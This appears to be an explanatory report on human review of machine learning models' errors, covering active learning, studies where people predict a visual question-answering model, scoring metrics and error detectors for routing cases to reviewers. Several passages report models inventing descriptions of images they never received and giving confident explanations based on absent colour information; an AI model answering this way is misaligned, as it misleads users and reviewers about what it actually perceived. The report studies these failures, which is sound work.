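# Human review of machine learning models' faults and knowledge gaps, and whether it improves people's understanding of the model

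## What it means to put a person in the loop, and what there is to understand

Human review of a machine learning model means that people go through the model's answers, look for the wrong ones, and act on what they find. Engineers call this keeping a "human in the loop". Reviewers may want to fix the model, or to learn when to rely on it and when to check its answers. Experiments give mixed results on whether seeing many of a model's mistakes helps people understand it better, partly because "understand" covers several different things.

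A machine learning model is a computer program that developers have fitted to a large number of examples rather than written rule by rule. For instance, they might adjust it until its outputs for photographs of skin closely match doctors' diagnoses. Its output for a new case is called a prediction, even if it isn't about the future, so "melanoma" is a prediction about a photograph. Many models also produce a confidence score, a number that should reflect how likely the prediction is to be right but can be badly off. A language model is fitted to huge amounts of text and produces text in response to text. Chatbots run on language models, many of which now take images as well.

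### One turn of the loop

In an invented case, patients photograph moles with their phones, and a clinic's classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) labels each photograph "suspicious" or "harmless".

1. The model answers. It labels 1,000 photographs a month and attaches a confidence score to each.
2. Someone, or some program, picks cases for review. The clinic's dermatologist has time for 50.
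3. She inspects them and compares the model's answers with her own judgement.
4. She learns something or corrects something. Of the 12 wrong answers she finds, 9 are on photographs that are out of focus. She can enter the right labels, and she can also take away the lesson that the classifier is unreliable on blurred photographs.
5. The model or its use changes. The developers retrain the classifier on her labels, or the clinic leaves the classifier alone and asks patients to retake blurred photographs.

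Then the next month's photographs come in. Step 2 matters a good deal because whether 9 blurred errors is a lot depends on how many blurred photographs the classifier got right, and she can only know that if her 50 include some of those.

Real classifiers can have the same weakness as the one in the made-up clinic. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, trained two image networks to tell melanoma from other skin lesions, then blurred the test photographs by increasing amounts. On unaltered photographs, at a threshold where it caught 84% of the melanomas, one of the networks, a Wide ResNet, correctly cleared 85% of the other lesions. At the heaviest blur, it cleared 35% while catching the same share of melanomas. They advise either making the classifier cope with such images or detecting them and keeping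 them out, which are the two versions of step 5.

### A better model or a better-informed person

Retraining the classifier and informing the dermatologist are separate aims, and a loop can achieve either without the other. Much of the technical work addresses only the model. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) gives the field's goal as an accurate model at minimum cost.

Active learning is the clearest example. Labelling takes a person's time, so the algorithm selects the cases whose labels should improve the model most. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the usual cycle. It starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The algorithm selects a case from the pool, often the one on which the model is least certain. A person labels it, and the algorithm refits the model with the new label and selects again. In Settles's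 example of 400 artificial data points from two overlapping groups, a simple classifier reached 70% accuracy when trained on 30 points picked at random and 90% when trained on 30 picked for uncertainty. On a real task, telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random selection and 81% with uncertainty-based selection.

Active learning can improve a model, but the person who labels the data may not learn much about it. This person is called an "oracle", and Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) object in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* that algorithm designers take the term rather literally, assuming that the annotator answers mechanically and without error, and giving her a minimal, opaque interface. The annotator cannot follow what the model is learning, so she has trouble telling when to stop. In the traditional set-up, she sees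 the case but not the model's answer to it. A dermatologist could label photographs this way for a year and still be unable to tell a colleague when to believe the classifier. Even if she did see the answers, she would probably come away with too low an opinion of the model, because the algorithm selects the cases where the model is least certain.

Some loops teach both the person and the model. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) describes a setting in which the person chooses the training examples, gets immediate feedback from the machine, and becomes better at choosing. She mainly learns how to train the machine, which is not quite the same as knowing when to rely on it. Improving the model and improving the person's understanding of it can also conflict. Once the developers have retrained the classifier on blurred photographs, the dermatologist's rule about blur may be out of date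 without her having been told.

### Faults and knowledge gaps

A fault is a wrong answer. A knowledge gap is something the task requires and the model lacks: a fact, a skill such as counting, or access to the evidence. Gaps can cause faults, but a model with a gap sometimes still answers correctly, so a reviewer can't tell from a right answer alone whether the model had what the task requires.

Suppose that nine in ten of the clinic's moles are harmless, and that the classifier can extract nothing from blurred photographs and labels every blurred photograph "harmless". A reviewer who only counts errors will find a respectable accuracy of about 90% on these photographs, and the gap will show only when a patient with a blurred photograph has a harmful mole.

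Petrie and colleagues found a gap of this kind by accident. Several thousand of the harmless moles in their image archive had a large coloured marking disk beside them, and in early experiments their networks picked up on the disks. A network that does this classifies those photographs correctly without having learned anything about moles from them. The team cropped the disks out. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* also mentions an earlier study in which skin markings had the opposite effect, raising the melanoma scores that networks gave to harmless moles.

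*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) gives perhaps the simplest example, a model that answered questions about pictures. When asked "What color is the banana?", it often answered "yellow" regardless of the picture. That is usually right, because most bananas are yellow, but it is wrong when the banana is green. The model also had no mechanism for counting, so it often answered "2" when asked how many of something there were, which is also right fairly often.

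That model is old, but much newer ones have a version of the problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images and video from six visual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and put the questions to four leading models of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. They did not point out that anything was missing, and typically described a picture that did not exist and reasoned from it. The same researchers then fine-tuned a small language model, which cannot take images, on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Although it had no information from the X-rays, it beat the leading image models on held-out questions, and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, likewise found that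 leading models often get medical image questions right with the image removed.

I̶t would be wrong to conclude that the four models cannot see.

The models did better with the images than without. But a right answer to such a question is weak evidence that the model used the image. This matters outside benchmarks. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing images, melanoma was among its most common diagnoses for skin, and a patient whose upload had silently failed could get the same diagnosis. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a partial remedy, which is to train a model to refuse when the image is blank or doesn't match the question. The trained model stopped answering questions about blank images, but it still answered some when given the wrong image of the right kind, and it declined some questions whose image was fine.

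Wrong answers do not always reveal a knowledge gap either. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) created a gap deliberately by giving greyscale pictures to models that answer questions about images, while their 160 participants saw them in colour. One model classified a summer scene as fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", though its input contained no colours. Explanations like this did not help participants work out that the models lacked colour information. They mostly made the models seem more competent, whether the answers were right or wrong.

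### Mental models, and four things that are easy to confuse

The dermatologist should come away from the loop with a good mental model, a working picture of what the classifier can do, where it fails and how it will respond to a given photograph. This does not require knowing how the classifier works inside. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) compare this to using a refrigerator. People can use the controls well without knowing the thermodynamics, as long as they can work out what turning the dial will do. In the experiment, 1,250 people saw social media posts in the order an unnamed algorithm had ranked them, then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They could predict even algorithms built on large language models, provided that the ranking followed a single familiar idea and applied it roughly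 as they would themselves. If any of these conditions failed, they were close to guessing, even with very simple algorithms.

Having a good mental model is easy to mix up with several neighbouring things, and studies differ in which of them they measure.

| | What it is | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the model | An attitude towards the model | A questionnaire |
| Feeling that one understands it | A judgement about oneself | A self-rating |
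| Being able to predict it | A skill | Comparing people's predictions with what the model did |
| Deciding well with its help | A result | Team accuracy: how often the final decision is right |

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) hypothesizes that satisfying explanations lead to a good mental model, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and good performance. The paper calls for separate measures to test this. Separate measures are useful because one step does not always lead to the next.

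How much people trust a model is a poor guide to how they use its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with the model's advice. Overreliance means accepting the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A nurse who accepts every answer from a classifier that is right 95% of the time will usually be right, but she overrelies in the other 5% of cases. She may not trust the classifier, and may accept its answers only because she has no time to do otherwise. Raees and Papangelis found 22 peer-reviewed studies that used people's behaviour to measure whether their reliance was appropriate, and nearly all of these studied novices.

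People can misjudge how well they understand a model. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave 107 online participants a model that predicted whether borrowers would default (a random forest, an older and fairly simple kind of model). On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their understanding at 4.33 on average before they saw explanations of the model's predictions and 4.75 afterwards. They then answered eight questions about how the model would behave and got 2.66 right on average, where guessing would have given 1.86. Their ratings fell only slightly after they took the test, but dropped to an average of 3.64 once they saw their results. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. People can also underestimate their understanding. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), a very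 small study of an interface about the risk of type 2 diabetes, six of nine participants understood the risk information better than they thought they did.

The gap between predicting a model and deciding well with it is the most troublesome of these, and *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates it. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain level, and was wrong on a quarter of them. The AI explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. One group of 183 people had to predict the AI's answers. They were right 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation and mostly preferred the similar meals. A different group had to judge the meals themselves with the AI's help, and those who got explanations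 mostly preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. Yet when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% with the lists. A designer could not have told from the predictions or the preferences which explanation protects people better against the AI's errors.

The researchers' explanation is that a prediction task forces people to pay attention to the AI, while someone with a decision to make can skip the explanation and go along with the recommendation. This is a serious objection to using prediction as a stand-in for good decisions. It seems to me

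an less for prediction as a measure of understanding. An experienced dermatologist can decide well while knowing nothing about the classifier, simply because she is good at moles. And if she can tell in advance that it will fail on a certain photograph, she has what she needs to overrule it, even if on a busy afternoon she doesn't.

In this report, understanding a model mainly means being able to predict whether it will be right or exactly what it will answer. The report also covers trust, people's sense that they understand the model, and the quality of decisions, as they relate to that ability.

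## Measuring understanding by asking people to predict the model

If understanding a model means being able to predict it, we can test people's understanding by comparing their predictions with what the model did. Chandrasekaran and colleagues set up two such tests in 2017, using the same model that answered "yellow" to questions about bananas. The model, which participants knew as Vicki, takes a picture and a question about it and picks one of 1,000 fixed answers. On a standard set of questions, it was right about 62% of the time, close to the best models of its day, compared with 83% for people.

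### The two tasks

In failure prediction, a person sees a picture and a question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. In knowledge prediction, the person sees the same things and picks the exact answer the model will give, right or wrong, from a searchable list of its 1,000 possible answers.

In both tasks the model's answer stays hidden until the person has responded. Showing it earlier would make knowledge prediction pointless. In failure prediction, someone who saw the answer "4" for a picture of two people could mark it wrong just by counting. With the answer hidden, people have to rely on their idea of which questions the model tends to get wrong, as they would when deciding whether to ask the model at all.

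Knowledge prediction requires more understanding of the model than failure prediction. People can often foresee a failure without knowing much about the model. For example, counting heads in a crowded street is difficult, so "wrong" is a fairly safe guess. To predict the answer itself, they need to know what the model does when it can't count. Knowledge prediction also works for questions with no correct answer, which can't be used for failure prediction. A model asked for the colour of an umbrella in a picture without one still answers, and people can try to predict what it will say. When asked about the colour of the grass in pictures without grass, this model tended to name one of the main colours in the picture.

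### What people expect before any training

Chandrasekaran and colleagues first tested people who had never seen the model at work. They recruited 88 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and told them little about the model except that it was an AI trained to answer questions about images. Across 1,000 picture-question pairs, the workers correctly predicted whether the model would succeed or fail 59.88% of the time. They would have scored 61.52% by always predicting success. When the researchers gave successes and failures equal weight, the workers scored 54.24%, compared with 50% for always predicting success, so they could tell successes from failures slightly better than chance.

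The published figures are enough to calculate how often people misjudged the model's right and wrong answers. The workers predicted success on 75.46% of the pairs, and 59.88% of their predictions were correct. Let s be the share of the model's right answers on which they predicted success, and f the same share for its wrong answers. Then 0.6152s + 0.3848f = 0.7546 and 0.6152s + 0.3848(1 − f) = 0.5988, which gives s = 79% and f = 70%. The workers therefore foresaw about three in ten of the model's failures, and predicted failure on about two in ten of the questions it got right. They often expected it to succeed at counting, one of its weakest skills.

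Another 173 people tried knowledge prediction, with 300 of the 1,000 questions paired with random pictures. They correctly predicted the model's answer 24.81% of the time. Always guessing "yes", the model's most common answer, would have been right 15.79% of the time.

### Fifty pictures with feedback

The main experiment in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people get better at predicting the model after watching it. It used 280 crowd workers and seven questions, which were about the species of an animal, the time of day, people's activities, whether it was raining, the type of room, the number of people and the colour of an umbrella.

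Each person did one task, with the same question asked about 100 pictures. The first 50 were for training. Some people got feedback on these right after each prediction. They saw a running score and whether the model had been right or, in knowledge prediction, what it had answered. Others went through the same 50 pictures without feedback. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which were the test. People earned about $3, plus a bonus that rose with their score.

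For failure prediction, each question was shown with a picture that somebody had really asked it about. For knowledge prediction, the researchers drew the pictures at random, and earlier research suggests that about 79% of such random pairs of question and picture make no sense.

| Average on the 50 test pictures | Failure prediction | Knowledge prediction |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
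| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |
| Always saying "right" | 58.29% | |
| Always naming the model's commonest answer overall ("no") | | 13.4% |
| Always naming its commonest answer to that question | | 31.43% |

Feedback added 13.09 points in failure prediction and 29.84 in knowledge prediction. These are large gains for 50 examples, but they are based on only some of the 280 workers, whom the researchers divided among many conditions. The 2017 version reports the same averages, with two people per question in each condition, so each of the four human averages seems to come from 14 people.

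The workers' comments suggest what they learned about the model. One person who received feedback thought that it "just goes for the brightest color in the pic". Another noticed that when a picture contained food, the model gave the time as noon or morning, and answered noon even when the food was plainly breakfast. Many commented that it was bad at counting and that its answers focused on the most prominent object. But one person who had done the failure task with feedback still could not work out what determined whether the model was right.

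### How much of the gain is more than a favourite answer

Some of the improvement in knowledge prediction requires very little understanding. When asked "Is it raining?", the model often answered "no" whatever the picture, so a person who notices this can do well by saying "no" 50 times. Always giving the model's most common answer to the question scores 31.43%, which is 10.16 points above people without feedback. People with feedback scored another 19.68 points higher. To get those extra points, about two thirds of the total 29.84-point gain, they had to vary their answers with the picture.

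Part of that may be knowledge of the model's wording. For "What time is it?", feedback taught people that the model answers with periods such as "daytime" rather than clock times. One worker complained about having to choose between ways of saying "night", since only the model's exact phrase counted. Knowing the model's phrasing is still knowledge about the model, but it would hardly help anyone anticipate a mistake.

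The failure-prediction gain is harder to interpret, because the 58.29% baseline is an average over all seven questions, and each person saw only one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model was right 80% of the time on four of the questions and 30% of the time on the other three. Always predicting "right" would then score 58.6% on average. But 50 rounds of feedback are enough to notice that the model is usually right about rooms, say, or usually wrong about umbrellas. People who learned only that, and gave the same answer for all 50 test pictures, would average 75.7%, almost exactly the trained group's score. The real figures for each question may have been quite different, but without a baseline for each one, nobody can tell how much of the 13.09-point gain came from knowing which pictures the model gets wrong.

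*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has an example of stricter comparisons.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* studies software agents that seek rewards in a simulated arena, and compares trained predictors with two baselines: always guessing the more common outcome, and assuming each agent's past accuracy will continue. The equivalent of the second baseline here would be to assume that the model's past accuracy on each question will continue.

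Another training method that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried shows why the test has to be separate from the training. In the 2017 version, they gave some people groups of 4 to 16 pictures for which the model had given the same answer, and asked them to guess that answer. These people scored 68.7% during training, against 49.3% for those who trained on single pictures. But when tested on single pictures, they scored 41.6%, against 51.1% for the others. The researchers think people looked for what the pictures in a group had in common and paid less attention to the details of each one.

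### Explanations and automatic detectors

The 2018 study also tested whether people predict better when they can see some of the model's inner workings. Some people saw bars for the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. Others saw attention maps, which highlight the parts of the picture and the words of the question to which the model gave most weight. A third group saw heat maps, made with a technique called Grad-CAM, of the regions of the picture that mattered most for the model's top answer.

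None of these made a statistically significant difference in either task. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried them with feedback throughout, with feedback in the training half only, and in the test half for people who had received no feedback. With so few people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. While piloting the tasks, the researchers found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. One worker remarked that the model could be looking at the right spot and still get the answer wrong.

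Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that this design is flawed because people saw explanations of the same cases they were predicting, and an explanation can reveal the answer. This flaw would normally make explanations look more useful than they are, so it is unlikely to explain a finding of no benefit.

For comparison, the researchers built several failure detectors, programs that estimate whether the model will be wrong on a case.

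| What the detector used | Accuracy at failure prediction |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its top answer | 60% |
| How spread out its confidence was over all answers | 60% |
| Its confidence in the top five answers | 61.43% |
| Features of the question and picture | 65% |
| Features of the question and the Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| Its confidence in all 1,000 answers | 81% |

The researchers drew no conclusions about whether people or programs are better at this, since the detectors trained on about 81,000 examples and the people on 50. But the detectors' results help explain the people's. Even with that much training, a detector that used the top five confidence values did only about three points better than always saying "right", so the bars probably contained little information for people to find. A detector did find useful information in the Grad-CAM maps, though people apparently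 did not.

### Scoring predictions about a model that is usually right

Always predicting that the 2018 model was right scored only 58.29%, because the model was often wrong. The same strategy scores much higher with a better model. Suppose the invented clinic's classifier is right on 90 of 100 photographs, so that always predicting "right" scores 90%. Twenty of the photographs are blurred, and 8 of the classifier's 10 errors are among those.

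Plain accuracy can give a higher score to someone who knows nothing about a classifier than to someone who knows one of its faults. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and 8 of its 10 errors are on the 20 blurred ones. A receptionist who knows nothing about the classifier predicts that it will be right every time and scores 90%. A nurse who has noticed that it often mislabels blurred photographs predicts failure on all 20 of them and success on the other 80. She is correct about 8 of the blurred photographs and 78 of the sharp ones, so she scores 86%.

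Balanced accuracy corrects this by scoring the model's successes and failures separately and averaging the two:

- **Plain accuracy** = correct predictions ÷ all predictions
- **Balanced accuracy** = ½ × (successes foreseen ÷ all successes + failures foreseen ÷ all failures)

The receptionist now gets ½ × (90/90 + 0/10) = 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and the nurse gets ½ × (78/90 + 8/10) = 83%. However, this score is noisier, because with only 10 failures, one lucky guess on a failure adds five percentage points.

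Yes-or-no predictions have a second problem. The classifier gets 12 of the 20 blurred photographs right, so if the nurse earns a bonus for accuracy, her best strategy is to say "right" for all 20 of those too. Her answers will then be identical to the receptionist's. Asking for a probability avoids this. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) uses an online game in which players see a question and give the probability, from 0 to 1, that GPT-4 will answer it correctly.

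Probabilities need scores of their own. One is expected calibration error, which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, apply to people's confidence in language models. It sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with how often the model was right there. Another is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened:

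- **Expected calibration error** = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|, where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N the total
- **Brier score** = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)², where p_i is the stated probability that the model is right on case i, and o_i is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong

Lower is better for both. Suppose the receptionist has heard that the classifier is right 90% of the time and says 90% for every photograph. The nurse gives the true rates, 60% for blurred photographs and 97.5% for sharp ones.

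| | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Nurse | 86% | 83% | 0 | 0.0675 |

Suppose a nurse and a receptionist each estimate how likely a model is to classify each of a set of photographs correctly. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the nurse can tell which photographs the model is more likely to get wrong. The receptionist gives every photograph the same probability, equal to the model's overall accuracy. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless another score shows that the person can tell likely failures from likely successes. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this ability, so the nurse does better on it.

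Steyvers and colleagues used a score called AUC to measure how well people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a person is more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants scored 0.59 with GPT-3.5, 0.60 with PaLM2 and 0.59 with a small version of GPT-4o. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions.

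Participants saw each answer with an explanation from the model, so they were not predicting failures in the strict sense. Seeing the answers would have made the task trivial if participants could check them, as with pictures of umbrellas, but most lacked the expertise to do so.

### When an expert simply gives the right answer

Knowledge prediction has a similar flaw, because someone who knows the subject can score well without knowing anything about the model. A dermatologist who has never seen the classifier at work could diagnose each mole herself and assume that the classifier agrees. If her diagnoses are all correct, she will predict its exact output on the 90 of 100 photographs that it diagnoses correctly.

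Researchers can tell people not to substitute their own answer for the model's. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instructs participants, under a heading marked very important, to guess the language model's answer even where they think it is wrong. Participants first see the model's answer to a related question, a variant of the task known as counterfactual simulation. But instructions don't help people who have no idea how the model differs from them, because they have little to go on except their own beliefs.

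A better remedy is to score separately the share of the model's wrong answers that the person predicted exactly. The new dermatologist scores 0 out of 10. Hase and Bansal similarly choose test cases on which the model is right half the time, so a person who always gives the true answer scores only 50%. In their experiment, students saw 16 examples of a model's behaviour and then predicted its output on new cases. Before seeing any explanations, they were right 69.7% of the time, so they had learned something about the model itself.

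The flaw probably affected the 2018 study less, because most of its knowledge-prediction questions didn't fit their pictures and had no correct answer for an expert to give.

Researchers can also test people only on the model's errors. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed crowd workers a photograph and its correct label, told them that an image classifier had got it wrong, and asked which of five labels it had given. This only works when there are more than two possible labels. In the clinic's case, anyone told that the correct label is "suspicious" and that the model got it wrong knows that the model answered "harmless". With two labels, the researcher has to include both errors and correct answers, and score them separately.

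Without any visual aids, workers picked the classifier's wrong label 81% of the time in one experiment and 73% in another, compared with 20% for guessing. These scores may overstate how well the workers understood the classifier, because the other four options were drawn at random from 1,000 labels. Often the classifier's label must have been the only one that resembled the photograph. The workers did best, at 87% and 84%, when the classifier had confused two things that look alike. They scored 75% and 59% when it had apparently relied on the surroundings, for instance by labelling a bathroom "shower curtain" when no curtain was visible. A fairer test would offer several plausible wrong labels.

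### Mechanism, other questions and memory

People can predict a model well and still be wrong about how it works. The worker who thought that the model picks the brightest colour had a usable rule for umbrellas, whether or not the model worked that way. Knowledge of the mechanism needs its own test, and people may do badly on it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a test in which 80 people read a model's written step-by-step reasoning and answered 50 multiple-choice questions about which steps depended on which. None got more than half right.

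A good score also shows only that people can predict the model on the kind of question tested. In the 2018 study, people who trained on a question about umbrellas never had to predict how the model would count people. The researchers kept each person to one question so that patterns would be easier to spot. Someone who asked such a model a different question each time, as in daily use, would probably learn more slowly. The researchers mention that in informal tests, people's ability to predict one such model carried over to another, but they give no figures. They also gave two experts a shorter failure-prediction test, without feedback. A researcher who worked on this type of model scored 80%, and one who worked in another area of computer vision scored 60%. This fits the idea that experience with similar models helps, but the comparison is between only two people.

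How long the knowledge lasts is unknown. The sessions took about 10 minutes for failure prediction and 24 for knowledge prediction, and people were tested right after training. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit. It tested 20 people on the same 20 questions about GPT-3.5-turbo before and after a lesson, all within 75 minutes. The 2018 study also did not test whether people who predict the model better make better decisions with it, and left that question to future work.

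Even a person who remembers everything they learned about a model can predict it wrongly after it changes. Carlini warns players that his questions are about GPT-4 as it was at launch, and that current models probably behave very differently.

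## How estimates of likely error choose the cases people review

The dermatologist in the invented clinic can inspect only a small share of the month's 1,000 photographs. If the classifier is right 90% of the time and she picks photographs at random, she will find no error in about nine out of ten. A failure detector lets her pick photographs that the classifier is more likely to have misclassified.

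1. The detector scores every case for likely error.
2. A program ranks the cases from most to least doubtful.
3. The most doubtful cases go to a person, up to a fixed number of reviews (the budget).
4. The clinic accepts the model's answers on all the others.

Some systems set a threshold on the score instead of fixing the number of reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes referee reports written by people from those that AI wrote or polished. If it accepts only labels with a confidence of at least 0.80, it handles 79% of the reports alone and labels 94.7% of those correctly, and people check the rest. When more cases are difficult, a threshold can increase the reviewers' workload, while a fixed number of reviews lets more errors through.

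*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it on another. If no threshold keeps both errors and reviewers' workload within limits, the system should not run unattended, and nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

### What a budget of 200 reviews buys

Let N be the number of cases, E the number of errors among them, B the number of reviews, and c the number of errors in the review queue.

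- **Share answered without review** (coverage) = (N − B) / N
- **Error rate among those answers** = (E − c) / (N − B)

A clinic that can review 200 of 1,000 cases accepts the model's answers on the other 800, so coverage is 80% however it picks the 200. If 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, picking at random catches 20 errors on average and leaves 80 among the 800 accepted answers, so the error rate is still 10%.

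How much a detector improves on this depends on how well it ranks answers by likely error. AUC measures that, as it did for people's confidence, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The number of errors in the top 200 also depends on how the scores are distributed, so the figures below assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

| How the 200 cases are picked | Errors caught | Reviews that find an error | Error rate among the 800 accepted |
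|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| Detector with AUC 0.60 | 30 | 15% | 8.75% |
| Detector with AUC 0.75 | 50 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Detector with AUC 0.90 | 76 | 38% | 3% |
| Perfect detector | 100 | 50% | 0% |

A detector with an AUC of 0.75 does much better than chance, but it still misses half the errors, and three quarters of the answers it flags for review are correct.

The table's figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she misses one in five, she corrects only 40 of the 50 errors in her queue. *Risk Is Not Review Value* makes a related point.

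*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can do anything about the error, how much harm it would do and how long the review takes. In its benchmark, with a review budget of 20%, ranking cases by all these factors led to nearly the same exposure to wrong answers as ranking by risk alone. The broader ranking did better on a different measure, but that advantage depended on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

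### Scores from the model's probabilities

A classifier usually gives a probability to every possible label, and the simplest detectors use only those numbers.

- **Top confidence** is the highest probability. Low values are doubtful.
- **Margin** is the highest probability minus the second highest. Low values are doubtful.
- **Entropy** is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the labels, and measures how spread out the probabilities are. High values are doubtful.

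With two labels, as in the clinic, top confidence, margin and entropy all rank the cases identically. With more labels, they can disagree. For example, a case with probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 has the same top confidence as one with 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The first case has a smaller margin (0.02 against 0.25), so it looks more doubtful by that measure, but its lower entropy (1.12 bits against 1.5) makes it look less doubtful.

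When people can review only a fixed number of cases, the selection depends only on how the cases are ranked by confidence, so inflated scores can still be useful, and correcting the inflation may not help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports 554 placement decisions that GPT-4.1 made from images. The model's average confidence was 97%, but it was right 53% of the time. Rescaling lowered the average confidence to 53%, but errors remained about as hard to find. The AUC, which measures how well the scores separate correct decisions from errors, went from 0.64 to 0.62.

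### Disagreement among samples or models

Many companies do not give customers their language models' probabilities. Customers can instead ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it answers, and count how often the answers agree. If 7 of 10 samples give the same answer, the agreement is 0.7. For longer answers, semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. Ten samples split into groups of 7, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 1.16 bits, and ten that all mean the same have an entropy of 0.

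Agreement among a model's repeated answers can help identify likely errors even when its stated confidence is useless. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small on-device language model that Apple makes available to developers. The model stated confidence near 99% whether it was right or wrong, and its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.53 on trivia and 0.52 on school mathematics. Agreement across five samples scored 0.75 and 0.79. This method requires five answers instead of one, and it misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

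Comparing different models should catch some of those repeated mistakes if the models fail on different cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by most of the models. This fell to 14% under a more lenient provisional grading, so the size of the overlap is uncertain, but the models' failures were correlated under both gradings. Models that fail on the same question may still give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would then flag the question.

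### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Developers can train a detector of likely errors if they have enough past cases marked right or wrong. The best detector that Chandrasekaran and colleagues built in 2018 was trained this way. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent one for content moderation, a simple linear model. Its inputs include top confidence, margin, entropy, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had marked the evidence or the policy as inconclusive.

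On about 900 text decisions by GPT-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong, the trained detector reached an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for top confidence. It sent 148 cases to people, while top confidence sent 339. The published costs imply that each method caught about 100 of the errors, so the detector's advantage was that reviewers checked fewer correct answers. Results on videos were mixed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the trained detector's AUC was 0.68, below the 0.75 for entropy alone.

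A review pays for itself only if its chance of finding an error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed error. Bachar and colleagues put that ratio at about 0.64, so roughly two in three reviews have to find an error. They report that their trained detector cut costs by 71% compared with the best simple score. However, their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, by leaving the error out of the total cost and then subtracting its value. Counting the saving once gives a cost of roughly $120 for the detector and $220 for the simple score, compared with $127 for accepting every answer without review. With a ratio of 0.1, which seems more realistic for a missed melanoma, even the random reviews in the example above would break even.

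Detectors that get only the question can send a case to a person before the model has run, but prediction is harder without an answer to examine. For *PredictaBoard* (2025), Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues trained such detectors for 41 language models, including versions of GPT-4o, on a large set of exam questions. Most performed close to chance, the best had an AUC near 0.7, and performance dropped on a different benchmark.

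A model's internal activations can indicate whether it will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of open models after they had read a question but before they began to answer. A linear detector trained on these activations for trivia questions also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did better than the models' stated confidence. This method requires access to the model's internals.

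### Asking the model whether it knows

The easiest score to obtain is a number that the language model writes when asked how confident it is. Researchers can ask before or after the model attempts the task. In a variant called P(True), they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability the model assigns to "true" as the score.

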